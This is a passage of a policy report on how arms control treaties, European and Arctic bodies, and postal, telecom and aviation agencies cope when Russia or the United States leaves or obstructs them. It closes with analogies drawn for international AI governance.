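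On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Russian government argued that American policy, including support for Ukraine, had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it had signed the treaty. The treaty had no provision for suspension, as the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* points out. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then retaliated by withholding its own detailed data and refusing Russian inspections. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches.

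For its last three years, New START therefore set limits that the two countries had almost no means of checking. The treaty allowed only one extension, which they had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits informally for another year, without inspections. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. An American official, Christopher Yeaw, said on 17 February that he knew of no agreement to observe them, according to RFE/RL.

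Negotiations had not started by late 2026. Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China, the newspaper Kommersant reported. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the three countries, along with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

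### What happens when inspections stop

A government accepts a limit on its own weapons because its rival accepts one too, and it needs a way to check that the rival is complying. New START's inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the warheads on it. Satellite images can show how many silos, submarines and bombers a country has, but they can't easily show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone. Many American and Russian missiles carry fewer warheads than they could, so either side could add more without building new missiles.

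Russia last declared its numbers in September 2022, when it had 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Schneider's *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026) cites an estimate by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, that Russia could deploy 2,475 warheads and the United States 3,570 if they filled their missiles and bombers. Without inspections, both countries could end up planning for more warheads even if neither cheats or wants a larger arsenal. An American planner who wants to match Russia needs about 1,550 warheads if inspectors can confirm that Russia is within the limit, but may want 2,475 to be safe if they can't. Russian planners would then see a real American increase of about 900 warheads, and would have to allow for another 1,100 that the United States could add.

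Adding warheads is also cheap. Schneider cites an estimate by the US Congressional Budget Office that raising the American total to 3,500 would cost only $100 million. But Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia could arm its bombers within days but would need months to load its submarines fully and several years to load its land-based missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes similar constraints on the American side and considers a maximum buildup highly unlikely. The danger is probably a gradual increase rather than a sudden one.

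Schneider's argument shows how a lack of inspections encourages worst-case planning. American inspectors last visited a Russian base in March 2020, and Schneider reasons that Russia could have added warheads to much of its force since then. By the end of the paper, Schneider calls this "likely" and concludes that the United States may already need about 4,600 deployed warheads. The State Department, by contrast, was highly confident that Russia undertook no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of that year.

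Small violations are hard to rule out without inspections. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia appears to be below the old limits, but their estimates for its missiles add up to about 1,596 warheads, slightly above the limit of 1,550. The difference could easily be an error in the estimate, and inspectors could have helped to settle whether Russia is over the limit. Kristensen and colleagues expect such estimates to become less reliable each year.

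### Treaties with two members and with many

A two-party treaty ends when either party withdraws. If Russia leaves an arms control treaty with the United States, the treaty no longer limits American weapons either. "A treaty requires at least two parties," Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote after New START expired. The studies that found most international organizations survive a withdrawal don't cover such treaties, because they counted only bodies with at least three members.

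A treaty with many members can remain legally in force after its most important members leave. The Open Skies Treaty had 34 members, which made 561 pairs of countries that could fly over each other and photograph military sites. After the United States and Russia left, it had 32 members and 496 pairs, 88% of the original pairs. But most of the remaining pairs are allies, with little to learn from such flights. The United States had flown about 200 missions over Russia before it left, and its allies could continue their own for another 13 months, until Russia left too.

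The CFE Treaty lasted longer without Russia, as the other 29 members kept it going after Russia suspended its participation in 2007, partly in the hope that Russia would come back. But it served little purpose in those years, because most of the remaining members belonged to NATO and the treaty was mainly meant to prevent a surprise attack between NATO and the Soviet bloc. When Russia formally withdrew in 2023, NATO's members suspended their obligations rather than keep limiting only their own forces.

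Extra members can therefore keep a treaty's meetings, staff and legal text in place for a state that might return, but they can't replace the restraint that state had accepted. The same would apply to a treaty on AI if the United States and China each accepted its limits mainly because the other did. If one left, the agreement of a hundred other governments would do little to persuade the other to continue.

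### What survived

The test-ban treaty's monitoring network survived best, even though the treaty has never entered into force. More than 300 stations around the world monitor for shock waves and radioactive traces from nuclear explosions. They detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. Russia hosts 32 of the network's planned facilities and said in 2023 that it would keep them running. Every member gets data from the whole network, so a host has good reason to keep contributing. But a host can switch its stations off. In August 2019, several Russian stations stopped sending data for days after an accident involving a nuclear-powered missile.

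The test-ban treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a smaller test in June 2020 and muffling it (DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). The network has survived, but members cannot request an inspection of the site until the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by several more states, including the United States, China and now Russia.

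Each country also kept its own satellites. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes that New START's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites or hiding weapons from them lapsed with the treaty. Satellites and other intelligence can still reveal a good deal. Without inspections, the United States relied on them to find that Russia might briefly have exceeded the warhead limit. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for a future treaty in which each side would verify the other's missile launchers and bombers mainly by satellite. This could work for launchers, but warheads would remain difficult to count.

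The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 and a 1988 agreement to announce missile launches do not depend on New START. Both countries benefit from knowing that a launch is only a test, so neither gains much by ending the announcements. Like postal rules, these arrangements solve a coordination problem, whereas the treaties that ended limited what each country could do.

### Violations and changed interests

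American officials argue that these treaties had failed before anyone left them. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that Russian violations of the INF and Open Skies treaties had put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage." Schneider cites a bipartisan commission that found Russia had violated or failed to comply with nearly every major arms control treaty with the United States over the previous 20 years. If they are right, the treaties' failure led to the withdrawals.

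In 2014, five years before it left the INF Treaty, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. If the United States had stayed, it would have been the only side observing the ban. But its withdrawal lifted the ban for both countries, and DiNanno said in 2026 that American missiles of the type the treaty had banned were close to deployment.

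The argument is weaker for Open Skies. Russia had restricted flights over a small part of its territory, and the United States responded by leaving the treaty, which meant giving up its own flights over all of Russia. Russia may have wanted to leave anyway, but it did so only after the United States had left, and it cited the American exit as a reason.

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty because American interests had changed; Russia had not significantly violated it. Arms control continued, and the two countries signed a new treaty on strategic warheads in May 2002, before the American withdrawal took effect, and New START eight years later. But in 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defenses. New START did not cover two of them, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and DiNanno later listed their exclusion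 among the treaty's flaws.

New START is harder to classify because Russia both violated the treaty and left it by refusing inspections and data. The cause was largely the war in Ukraine rather than the treaty itself. American interests had also changed. DiNanno complained that New START covered "exactly zero" Chinese weapons and expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China refuses to negotiate limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. A treaty can thus cover a shrinking share of the world's weapons even if all its members stay, if a state outside it expands its arsenal fast enough.

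The treaty's limits seem to have roughly held for three years after Russia stopped inspections. That suggests both governments still found them useful, which supports the view that interests matter more than membership. But Putin offered to keep to them for only one year after the treaty expired, until February 2027, and said Russia would then reconsider. By then the United States will have gone almost seven years without inspecting a Russian missile.

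## European and Arctic bodies without Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the other members of several European and Arctic bodies had to decide whether to keep it, and their options depended on each body's rules. The Council of Europe could expel a member by vote, and it expelled Russia within three weeks. The Arctic Council and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) work by consensus, so neither could easily remove Russia. The other Arctic states stopped meeting Russian officials in the Arctic Council, while Russia kept its seat and veto at the OSCE.

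### Expulsion, suspension and withdrawal

A state that withdraws chooses the timing, and normally keeps its vote and owes dues until the notice period ends. Expulsion lets the other members set the date and put their reasons on record. Suspension removes a state's vote or seat but not its obligations, and members can lift it if the state changes its conduct.

Forced exits are fairly rare. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 488 exits since 1914, of which about 80% were withdrawals and the rest were suspensions. A suspension can lead to a permanent exit. When West African governments suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after military coups, the three left the regional bloc and formed their own alliance.

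*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that after an exit of either kind, political risk firms are more likely to downgrade a country, and the country is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Neither penalty could have worried Russia much in 2022, since it was already under heavy sanctions and has a permanent seat.

### The Council of Europe

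The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and separate from the European Union, promotes human rights and democracy. On 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion of Ukraine, 42 of the Council's 47 members voted to suspend Russia (*Russia in the Council of Europe*). Russia sent a letter of withdrawal on 15 March, shortly before the Council's parliamentary assembly voted on removing it. The member governments expelled Russia the next day anyway.

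The difference affected when Russia's membership ended. Under Article 7 of the Council's statute, a voluntary withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year, so Russia would have remained a suspended member until December. Article 8 lets governments ask a serious violator to withdraw and end its membership if it refuses. They had never used this power to remove a member, and Vogiatzis (2022), in *‘No Longer a Member State of the Organisation’*, points out that they skipped the request and expelled Russia immediately. Greece's military government used the same tactic with more success in 1969, when it announced its withdrawal before the others could act and legally remained a member until the end of the next financial year.

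Expulsion also reduced what Russia formally owed. It owed dues only up to 16 March, about a fifth of the year, plus any arrears (eucrim's *Russian Federation Ceases to be a Member of the CoE*). Russia had been contributing roughly €34 million a year, or 7% of the budget. The other 46 members agreed to cover the loss, which raised their contributions by about 7.5% on average.

The Council of Europe had been less willing to lose Russia's money before. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly took away the Russian delegates' voting rights. Russia stopped paying in 2017. Two years later the assembly restored the voting rights, and Russia resumed its payments.

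The most important loss was legal protection. The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty open only to the Council's members, lets people sue their governments at a court in Strasbourg. A state that renounces it remains bound for six months, but it was unclear whether this applied after an immediate expulsion. Vogiatzis leaned toward the view that the convention stopped applying to Russia on 16 March, but the court decided it could hear complaints about anything Russia did up to 16 September 2022 (Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be a Party to the European Convention* (2022)). Those six months included some of the worst abuses of the war in Ukraine.

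When the convention ceased to apply, about 17,450 applications against Russia were pending, and Russia had not fully carried out more than 2,100 earlier judgments. The court continued to process the applications without Russia's cooperation and reduced the backlog to about 8,000 by the end of 2024. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down a Malaysian airliner in 2014. But a Russian law of June 2022 rejects all judgments that became final after 15 March of that year. Russia has also never paid the nearly €1.9 billion that the court awarded in 2014 to shareholders of Yukos, an oil company the state had broken up.

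Russia had been a poor member for years, though it had usually paid compensation in routine cases. More than 140 million people in Russia can no longer take their government to the court over anything it has done since September 2022. Ukrainians under Russian occupation cannot sue Russia there over later abuses either, although the expulsion was meant partly to support them.

The remaining members of the Council of Europe became more united, at least about the war. In 2023 they set up a register of war damage in Ukraine, and in 2025 the Council agreed with Ukraine to create a special tribunal for the crime of aggression. This fits the idea that an exit leaves more like-minded members behind, though the war probably did more to unite them than Russia's absence. They still disagree on other matters, and in May 2025 nine governments publicly criticized the European Court of Human Rights' rulings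 on migration.

### The Arctic Council

The Arctic Council deals with the environment, science and development, but not military security. Its members are Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. Six Indigenous organizations also take part. The eight governments set up the Council by a declaration in 1996 and decide by consensus. Balton and Haig (2026) explain in *Revitalizing the Arctic Council* that the other seven therefore cannot expel Russia without its consent. Russia was chairing the Council when it invaded Ukraine. The other seven responded in March 2022 by boycotting the Council, and have since returned in stages.

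| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| June 2022 | The seven restart projects without direct Russian participation, about 60% of the total |
| May 2023 | Norway takes over the chair from Russia |
| September 2023 | The Council's expert working groups may resume work in writing, with Russia included |
| Early 2024 | Working groups start meeting online with all eight states |
| May 2025 | Denmark takes the chair; members approve 41 projects for 2025–2027, including the first new ones since the invasion |
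| May 2027 | Sweden is due to take the chair |

By late 2026 ministers had still not met, and the working groups could not meet in person. Online meetings work badly because participants are spread across the Arctic's time zones and some live in villages with poor connections. Without ministers, the Council is less likely to start anything ambitious. Its chair, Kenneth Høegh, meets members in smaller groups instead and calls the Council "alive and kicking." A Danish colleague told Thorsson (2026, *Kenneth Høegh’s mission to keep the Arctic talking*) that the Council could not function normally without a satisfactory end to the war.

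These limits are a political choice. Russia and nine other parties to a fisheries agreement for the central Arctic Ocean have met in person every year since it took effect in 2021. Balton and Haig want the working groups to do the same. Western governments object that such meetings would help normalize relations with Russia while it is still fighting in Ukraine.

Russia has remained a member, and one of its officials chairs the working group on the marine environment. But it has stopped paying its modest share of the secretariat's costs. Balton and Haig say it stopped in 2022, while Thorsson says 2024, perhaps because Russia did not announce the decision until February 2024. In 2025 Russia also blocked a workshop on search and rescue that other members supported.

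In September 2026, a Russian official denied that Moscow wanted to replace the Arctic Council with other forums (Sputnik's *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026)). On 5 December, a Russian academic told the state-owned Sputnik that the Council was the only remaining forum for all eight Arctic states, but that substantive dialogue was very unlikely to resume soon.

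### Measuring the data lost from the Russian Arctic

Russia has about half of the Arctic's coastline, land and people, so a boycott of Russia leaves a large gap in Arctic science. Satellites can measure some changes there, but researchers need instruments on the ground to check the satellite data and to measure things such as soil carbon.

López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change*, measured the effect of losing the Russian stations in INTERACT, the largest network of northern research stations. They used eight climate models to estimate conditions at 60 stations, 17 of them in Russia, and across the Arctic as a whole. They then compared conditions at the stations with those across the Arctic, both with and without the Russian stations.

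| Median condition | Whole Arctic | All 60 stations | 43 stations outside Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon in vegetation (kg per m²) | 0.559 | 0.349 | 0.163 |
| Carbon in soil (kg per m²) | 9.52 | 5.76 | 4.92 |
| Net carbon uptake by plants (g per m²) | 46.1 | 48.6 | 20.2 |
| Precipitation (mm per year) | 490 | 588 | 625 |
| Air temperature (°C) | −7.7 | −5.3 | −4.6 |

Even with Russia, the network was biased toward warmer, wetter places with less vegetation. Without Russia, the median for carbon in vegetation falls from 38% below the true Arctic figure to 71% below, largely because the network loses Siberia's forests. The median for plant uptake goes from 5% too high to 56% too low. Most of the error for soil carbon predates the war.

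López-Blanco and colleagues also compared the full range of conditions at stations with the range across the Arctic. They measured bias as the largest gap, at any level of a variable such as vegetation, between the share of Arctic land below that level and the share of stations below it. For example, if 30% of the land but 60% of stations have less than a certain amount of vegetation, the gap at that level is 30 percentage points. For vegetation and precipitation, excluding Russia increased the bias about as much as almost 80 years of climate change would under a very high emissions scenario.

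That comparison shows that the remaining stations are a poor sample of the Arctic. This makes errors in estimating change more likely, but the study does not measure those errors. The conditions are also estimates from models, and not every station measures all of them. Aarhus University's *The war in Ukraine hits climate science* presents the comparison as a warning that the climate may already have changed as much as scientists expected by 2100, which the study does not show.

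Other countries can replace only some of what Russia provided. Schuur, Pallandt and Göckede (2024), in *Russian collaboration loss risks permafrost carbon emissions network*, scored how well the sites that measure carbon dioxide and methane escaping from the Arctic cover the region's ecosystems, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full network scored 0.55. Removing the 27 Russian sites reduced this to 0.36, and building 27 new ones in North America would raise it only to 0.43. Some Russian landscapes have no North American equivalent, so adding even more sites there would not fully restore the lost coverage.

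Ending the boycott would not necessarily bring the data back, because Russia is also restricting access. Conway (2026), in *Arctic Technical Cooperation Amid Geopolitical Fragmentation*, reports that Russian scientists must now clear papers with censors, and that a 2025 law lets the security services monitor their foreign contacts. The authorities arrested a public health researcher, Aleksei Dudarev, for treason after he contributed to an Arctic Council program. The Soviet Union also kept some Arctic weather data secret until the mid-1980s, but made up for this by sharing extra data that it considered harmless. Conway thinks a similarly limited exchange is the most realistic hope now.

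Arctic science also depends heavily on the United States. American agencies fund or help to fund 23 of the 31 observing systems examined in *Assessing the State of the Arctic Observing Network* (Starkweather, Armstrong and Shapiro, 2025). These systems supply an American report, so the sample may exaggerate the US share. The same agencies are losing staff and money, so a second large gap could open even without the United States leaving any institution.

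### The Baltic and Barents councils

Russia withdrew from the Council of the Baltic Sea States in May 2022, two months after its suspension. The remaining members, ten countries and the European Union, have continued the council's work. Russia has only two short stretches of Baltic coast, though one includes the St. Petersburg area, a major source of the sea's traffic and pollution.

The Barents Euro-Arctic Council, created to link Russia's northwest with its Nordic neighbors, depended more on Russia, which left in September 2023. The remaining members can still cooperate with each other, but not with the Russian part of the region, which has most of its land and people.

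### A veto inside the OSCE

The OSCE monitors elections and tries to prevent conflicts among 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. Its members can act against a serious violator without that state's consent if all the others agree, as they did when they suspended Yugoslavia in 1992. Belarus would almost certainly have blocked any such action against Russia.

Russia could therefore use its veto against the OSCE's work on the war. In March 2022 it refused to extend the monitoring mission in Ukraine, the organization's largest, and the mission had to close. Other members have since paid for a smaller program there with voluntary contributions. They have also sent experts to investigate abuses, using a procedure that does not require consensus.

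The OSCE also had no approved budget from January 2022 until March 2026. It ran on monthly payments based on the 2021 budget of €138.2 million, while inflation reduced their value by about a sixth. Russia was the main obstacle, largely because it objected to the OSCE's work on elections and human rights. But the deadlock began before the invasion, and Armenia and Azerbaijan also blocked budgets over their own conflict, according to *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (Liechtenstein, 2026).

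In December 2025 the United States demanded that the OSCE cut its budget by more than 10% and hinted that it might leave. Members finally approved a budget of €123.1 million, 10.9% below the 2021 level, and more than 100 of about 2,000 staff had to leave. Russia and the United States had thus both weakened the OSCE while remaining members.

### Out, partly in, or in with a veto

| | Council of Europe: Russia out | Arctic Council: Russia partly in | OSCE: Russia in with a veto |
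| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | Lost about 7%, which other members replaced | Lost Russia's small share; the secretariat has also had cuts | Frozen for four years, then cut by 10.9% |
| Decisions | Easier on Ukraine | Expert projects continue, without ministers | Any member can block a budget or mission |
| Coverage of Russia | None for conduct after September 2022 | Russian experts take part, but much field data is missing | Formally complete, but no mission that Russia opposes |

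The OSCE kept Russia as a member but had little more control over Russia's conduct than the Council of Europe had after expelling it. OSCE monitors need the host's permission and a consensus among members to operate, so Russia's membership was of little use once it refused both. Its membership did preserve a place to talk, which could be valuable if the OSCE is asked to monitor a ceasefire.

Expulsion made more sense for the Council of Europe than for the Arctic Council, because the Council of Europe's court can still protect people in 46 countries without Russian help. The Arctic Council can't study the whole Arctic without Russian territory, so its members have a stronger reason to put up with a difficult partner.

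## Why great powers rarely leave postal, telecommunications and aviation bodies

Russia lost its place in the Council of Europe but stayed in three UN agencies that handle more routine business: the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It remained in ICAO even after the other members voted it off the governing council in 2022 and refused it a seat again in 2025. Japan and Germany likewise remained in the postal and telecommunications unions after quitting the League of Nations, as did the Soviet Union during its absence from the WHO.

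### What members get every day

The Congressional Research Service's *Universal Postal Union to Convene an Extraordinary Congress* explains that each of the UPU's 192 members names a postal operator to carry out its duties under the union's treaties. That operator must deliver mail from all the other members. The sending country's operator keeps the postage and pays the receiving operator a fee, called terminal dues, for sorting and delivery. A letter can therefore go from Kenya to Peru without a separate agreement between the two countries.

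The ITU's members divide the radio spectrum among uses such as broadcasting, aviation and mobile phones, in a treaty they revise every few years. The ITU also keeps the international register of frequencies and satellite positions. A company that wants to operate a satellite applies through its government, and other governments can object if they expect interference. Once the satellite is on the register, later users must avoid interfering with it.

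ICAO's members agree on minimum standards for matters such as pilot licenses, aircraft safety and air traffic control. They must accept each other's licenses and safety certificates if they meet these standards. Otherwise an airline that flew to 30 countries might need 30 approvals for the same plane and crew.

These bodies mostly solve coordination problems, so a state that leaves hurts itself first. If the United States left the UPU, its postal service would need new terms with those of the 191 other members, each of which would need new terms only with the United States. If it left the ITU, American satellite operators would have a weaker claim to protection from interference. Members can also stay without accepting every rule. A government that does not follow an ICAO standard can usually notify the others of the difference.

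The harm from being outside these bodies depends on how much a country deals with the rest of the world. The Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO until 1970, and few foreign airlines crossed its territory during that time. A large country can also limit the damage through separate agreements with its main partners, as the United States planned to do when it gave notice in 2018 that it would leave the postal union.

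### The American notice to the postal union

The United States objected to the postal rates for small packages from China. Under a system dating from 1969, postal services in developing countries paid lower terminal dues than those in rich countries, and China still benefited after becoming a leading exporter. A Chinese seller could sometimes send a package to an American customer for less than an American competitor paid to send one across town. In August 2018 President Trump ordered officials to seek rates that covered the full cost of delivery. Talks at a UPU congress failed, and in October the United States gave the required one year's notice of withdrawal. It offered to rescind the notice if members changed the rates.

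Peter Navarro, the White House trade adviser who led the American delegation, put the United States Postal Service's (USPS) yearly loss at $300 million to $500 million. GAO's *International Mail* (2024) gives a much lower loss on incoming mail, $135 million in fiscal 2016. After increases in terminal dues and several new bilateral agreements, USPS reported that incoming mail as a whole covered its costs in fiscal 2018, which ended about two weeks before the notice. Some Chinese packages may still have lost money. Navarro may also have been counting what USPS would have earned at domestic prices rather than its actual losses.

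An exit would have put a larger sum at risk, since USPS earned $595 million more from inbound and outbound international mail in fiscal 2018 than it spent on it. The letter carriers' union, NALC, therefore opposed leaving. Online merchants would have had to turn to private carriers, which PARCEL's *The UPU and You* said might be untenable for businesses that depended on cheap or free shipping.

UPU members voted by post in June 2019 to hold a special congress, only the third in the union's history. It met in Geneva in late September, about three weeks before the American withdrawal was due to take effect. The United States wanted to let every country set its own rates immediately. Members rejected this in a secret ballot by 78 votes to 57, with nine abstentions, according to CEP-Research's *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues* (2019). The next day they approved a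 compromise without a vote, and the United States withdrew its notice.

The compromise let any country that received more than 75,000 metric tons of letters and small packages a year set its own rates from July 2020. Only the United States qualified. Its rates could not exceed 70% of the domestic price for an equivalent item, and this ceiling would rise by one percentage point a year to 80%. If USPS charged $10 to deliver a package domestically, it could at first charge a foreign post up to $7, and eventually up to $8.

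CEP-Research's *USA claims “total victory” in UPU compromise deal* reports that other members would move toward setting their own rates over five years from January 2021. Yearly increases could not exceed 15% in the first two years, 16% in the next two and 17% in the last. Including a 5% rise in 2020, the rates of large developed countries could rise by 119%. A Chinese postal official expected China's costs to almost triple. About 45 developed countries could also set their own rates on American packages in response to the new American rates, according to Mailing Systems Technology's *The US Remains in the UPU but Changes Are Ahead in 2020* (2020).

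In return, the United States agreed to pay the UPU $40 million over five years, with $16 million for security and electronic data exchange and $24 million for the union's long-term liabilities. Navarro denied that this amounted to buying the deal. At $8 million a year, the payment was less than 3% of even his lower estimate of the yearly loss.

The threat worked partly because many other members wanted higher rates too. The American proposal won 57 votes, 42% of those cast for or against it. Announcing the deal, the union's head said it had averted the possible exit of one member and of "many other disappointed countries," the UPU reported. Members could also meet the American demand by changing a price, which was easier than reversing a political decision such as UNESCO's admission of Palestine.

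### What the higher rates changed

The figures below come from the GAO report, except that the last two columns are calculated from its totals.

| Fiscal year | Incoming pieces (millions) | Revenue from incoming mail ($ millions) | Revenue per incoming piece | Surplus on all international mail ($ millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 659 | 966 | $1.47 | 710 |
| 2019 | 578 | 1,145 | $1.98 | 432 |
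| 2021 | 214 | 869 | $4.06 | 627 |
| 2022 | 171 | 677 | $3.97 | 411 |

USPS earned twice as much per incoming piece in 2022 as in 2019, but it handled less than a third as many, and its surplus on international mail was slightly smaller. USPS officials told GAO that the new rates were the main reason for the fall in incoming mail, though the pandemic had begun to ground flights a few months earlier and new customs rules had raised costs. They also thought revenue would have fallen further without the new rates.

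Other countries also raised their rates on American packages, and many American businesses switched to private carriers for outgoing mail. The United States got the rates it had demanded, but the main American beneficiaries were probably private carriers and companies that competed with Chinese sellers, not the postal service.

### The customs changes of 2025

Until 2025, packages worth up to $800 could enter the United States duty-free. The government ended this exemption for packages from China and Hong Kong in May and for all others on 29 August. It also required carriers, or firms that US customs had approved, to collect and pay the duty. Airlines had never collected duties on mail and were unwilling to start, and most foreign posts had no link to an approved firm.

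The UPU (2025) reported that on the day the rule took effect, mail to the United States was 81% below the level of the previous Friday. By early September, 88 postal operators had told the union that they were suspending some or all of their service. On 5 September the union released software that let posts calculate the duty and charge the sender. But it worked only for posts with compatible sales systems, and on 3 October traffic was still 70.7% below its earlier level. The union then released a complete system for collecting duties and paying them to US customs, using a customs platform that, according to the UPU, 176 operators already used. FreightWaves' *De minimis light?* reported that only a handful of operators had resumed service by then, with Germany's DHL and Australia Post among the first.

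The United States remained a UPU member throughout, which kept the postal rules in place, but these were of little use when customs rules stopped the mail. The episode gives a rough idea of how quickly an exit could disrupt deliveries, although postal operators would have a year's notice to prepare for an exit. The union's technical staff were useful because they could build one system for many countries, including small ones that could not easily have built their own.

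Trade policy is still affecting the mail. In the year to July 2026, volumes fell 9.8% on a typical international route, although total shipments rose 21.1%, according to Arete News' *U.N. postal agency warns tariffs and conflict shrink global delivery routes* (2026). Both can be true if growth was concentrated on a few busy routes. A UPU report summarized in Post & Parcel's *UPU* (2026) attributes thinner service on several routes to changing trade policies, and Arete News also mentions armed conflict.

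### Which technical bodies the United States left

Technical and scientific organizations die at about half the rate of economic ones, which gives this pattern some support. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate a coefficient of about −0.75 for the technical and scientific group, which puts the hazard ratio between about 0.25 and 0.90. But general-purpose organizations had an even lower ratio, 0.17, so the kind of problem an organization deals with can't be the whole explanation. The model also measures the death of organizations rather than the withdrawal of great powers from them.

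The American exit list of January 2026 is a more direct test. It left out the UPU, the ITU, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets safety and pollution rules for ships. But it included some small technical bodies, among them the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the Pan-American Institute for Geography and History, according to AP's *US will exit dozens of international organizations* (2026). The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of them on the list.

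Technical work alone therefore doesn't keep a great power in an organization. A government that leaves the lead and zinc group loses its seat at the group's meetings and some access to statistics, but the country's mines can still sell metal as before. If the country leaves the postal union, its post office has to replace the terms on which it exchanges mail with the rest of the world.

American officials also had a strategic reason to stay. They told AP that they wanted more influence in standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, such as the ITU, the IMO and the ILO. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) reports that Michael Waltz, at his confirmation hearing as ambassador to the UN, called countering China "absolutely critical" and said that China was trying to define standards in aviation and telecommunications. Chinese officials had headed both the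 ITU and ICAO until a few years earlier. The French research institute IDDRI concludes that the United States has stayed in bodies where its economic interests are at stake, such as the IMO and the WTO.

### Fighting from inside

Great powers that stay in an organization continue their disputes inside it. At an ITU conference in Dubai in 2012, 89 countries signed a revised telecommunications treaty, but the United States and 54 others refused, largely because they feared it would give governments more control over the internet. ICAO invited Taiwan, which manages some of East Asia's busiest airspace, to its assembly as a guest in 2013 but not in 2016, after relations between Beijing and Taipei had worsened.

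The dispute over shipping emissions was more damaging. In April 2025 IMO members voted 63 to 16 to provisionally approve a plan to charge large ships $100 or $380 per metric ton for emissions above set limits. The American delegation had walked out of the talks. Before the final vote in October, the United States threatened governments that supported the plan with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. Saudi Arabia then proposed a year's delay, which passed 57 to 49. China, which had supported the plan in April, voted for the delay.

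Leaving the IMO would have served the United States less well than staying. Ports in countries that adopted the charge could have applied it to visiting American ships anyway, because the IMO's pollution treaty bars members from treating outsiders' ships more favorably. As a member, the United States could help stop the charge for everyone. Delaying the decision until at least October 2026 took only a simple majority, whereas adopting the plan would have required two-thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting.

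The IMO's carbon charge also poses a different problem from its safety rules. Shipowners benefit when ports everywhere accept the same safety certificate, but they pay an emissions charge for a benefit the whole world shares. Members created a source of conflict among the great powers by adding such a charge to a body that mainly coordinates, though none of them left.

### Which AI tasks are similar

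For any task in AI governance, it is worth asking whether a state that ignored the common rule would mainly hurt itself.

| AI task | What happens to a great power that ignores the rule | Closest comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common formats for AI systems to exchange data | Its companies' products work less well with foreign ones | Postal and radio rules |
| A standard format for incident reports | It finds other countries' reports harder to compare with its own | Postal and radio rules |
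| Mutual recognition of safety tests | Its developers must repeat tests abroad | Aircraft certificates |
| Prompt reporting of its own incidents | It avoids embarrassment and may still learn from others' reports | Partly a limit on conduct |
| Limits on training powerful models | Its developers may gain on their rivals | Arms control, the shipping charge |

Technical standards and reporting formats for AI are similar to international postal rules. A great power would have good reason to keep using them, and to stay in the body that wrote them so that it could influence the next version. But the leading AI powers may be large enough to set standards by themselves. If most of the world's businesses used American models, they would probably adopt those models' formats, even if an international body had agreed on different ones.

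A single task, such as incident reporting, can involve both kinds of problem. Governments gain from describing AI failures in the same terms, but a government that admits a serious failure may embarrass itself or reveal a weakness to a rival. A common form doesn't remove the temptation to hide failures. Mutual recognition of tests could have a similar problem, because a country might make its own tests easier to pass in order to attract developers, and others would then stop accepting the results.

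Limits on training have little in common with postal rules, because a country that ignored the limits could gain a commercial or military advantage. A body that handled both formats and training limits might keep its great powers, since they would want a say over the formats. But they could then use their votes to block the limits.

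## Whether overlapping institutions absorb a major power's exit

If one body handles every task, a major power can disrupt them all by blocking decisions or leaving. Governments could instead spread the tasks over several bodies, some of which overlap. How much this helps depends largely on whether the major power would leave those bodies one at a time or all at once.

### The case for duplication

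Governments usually treat duplication as waste. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau opened an article on the subject by describing an emergency landing he had been through. The airliner's rudder was faulty, and the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau attributed an airliner's reliability to its redundancy, meaning it has more than one way to perform important tasks.

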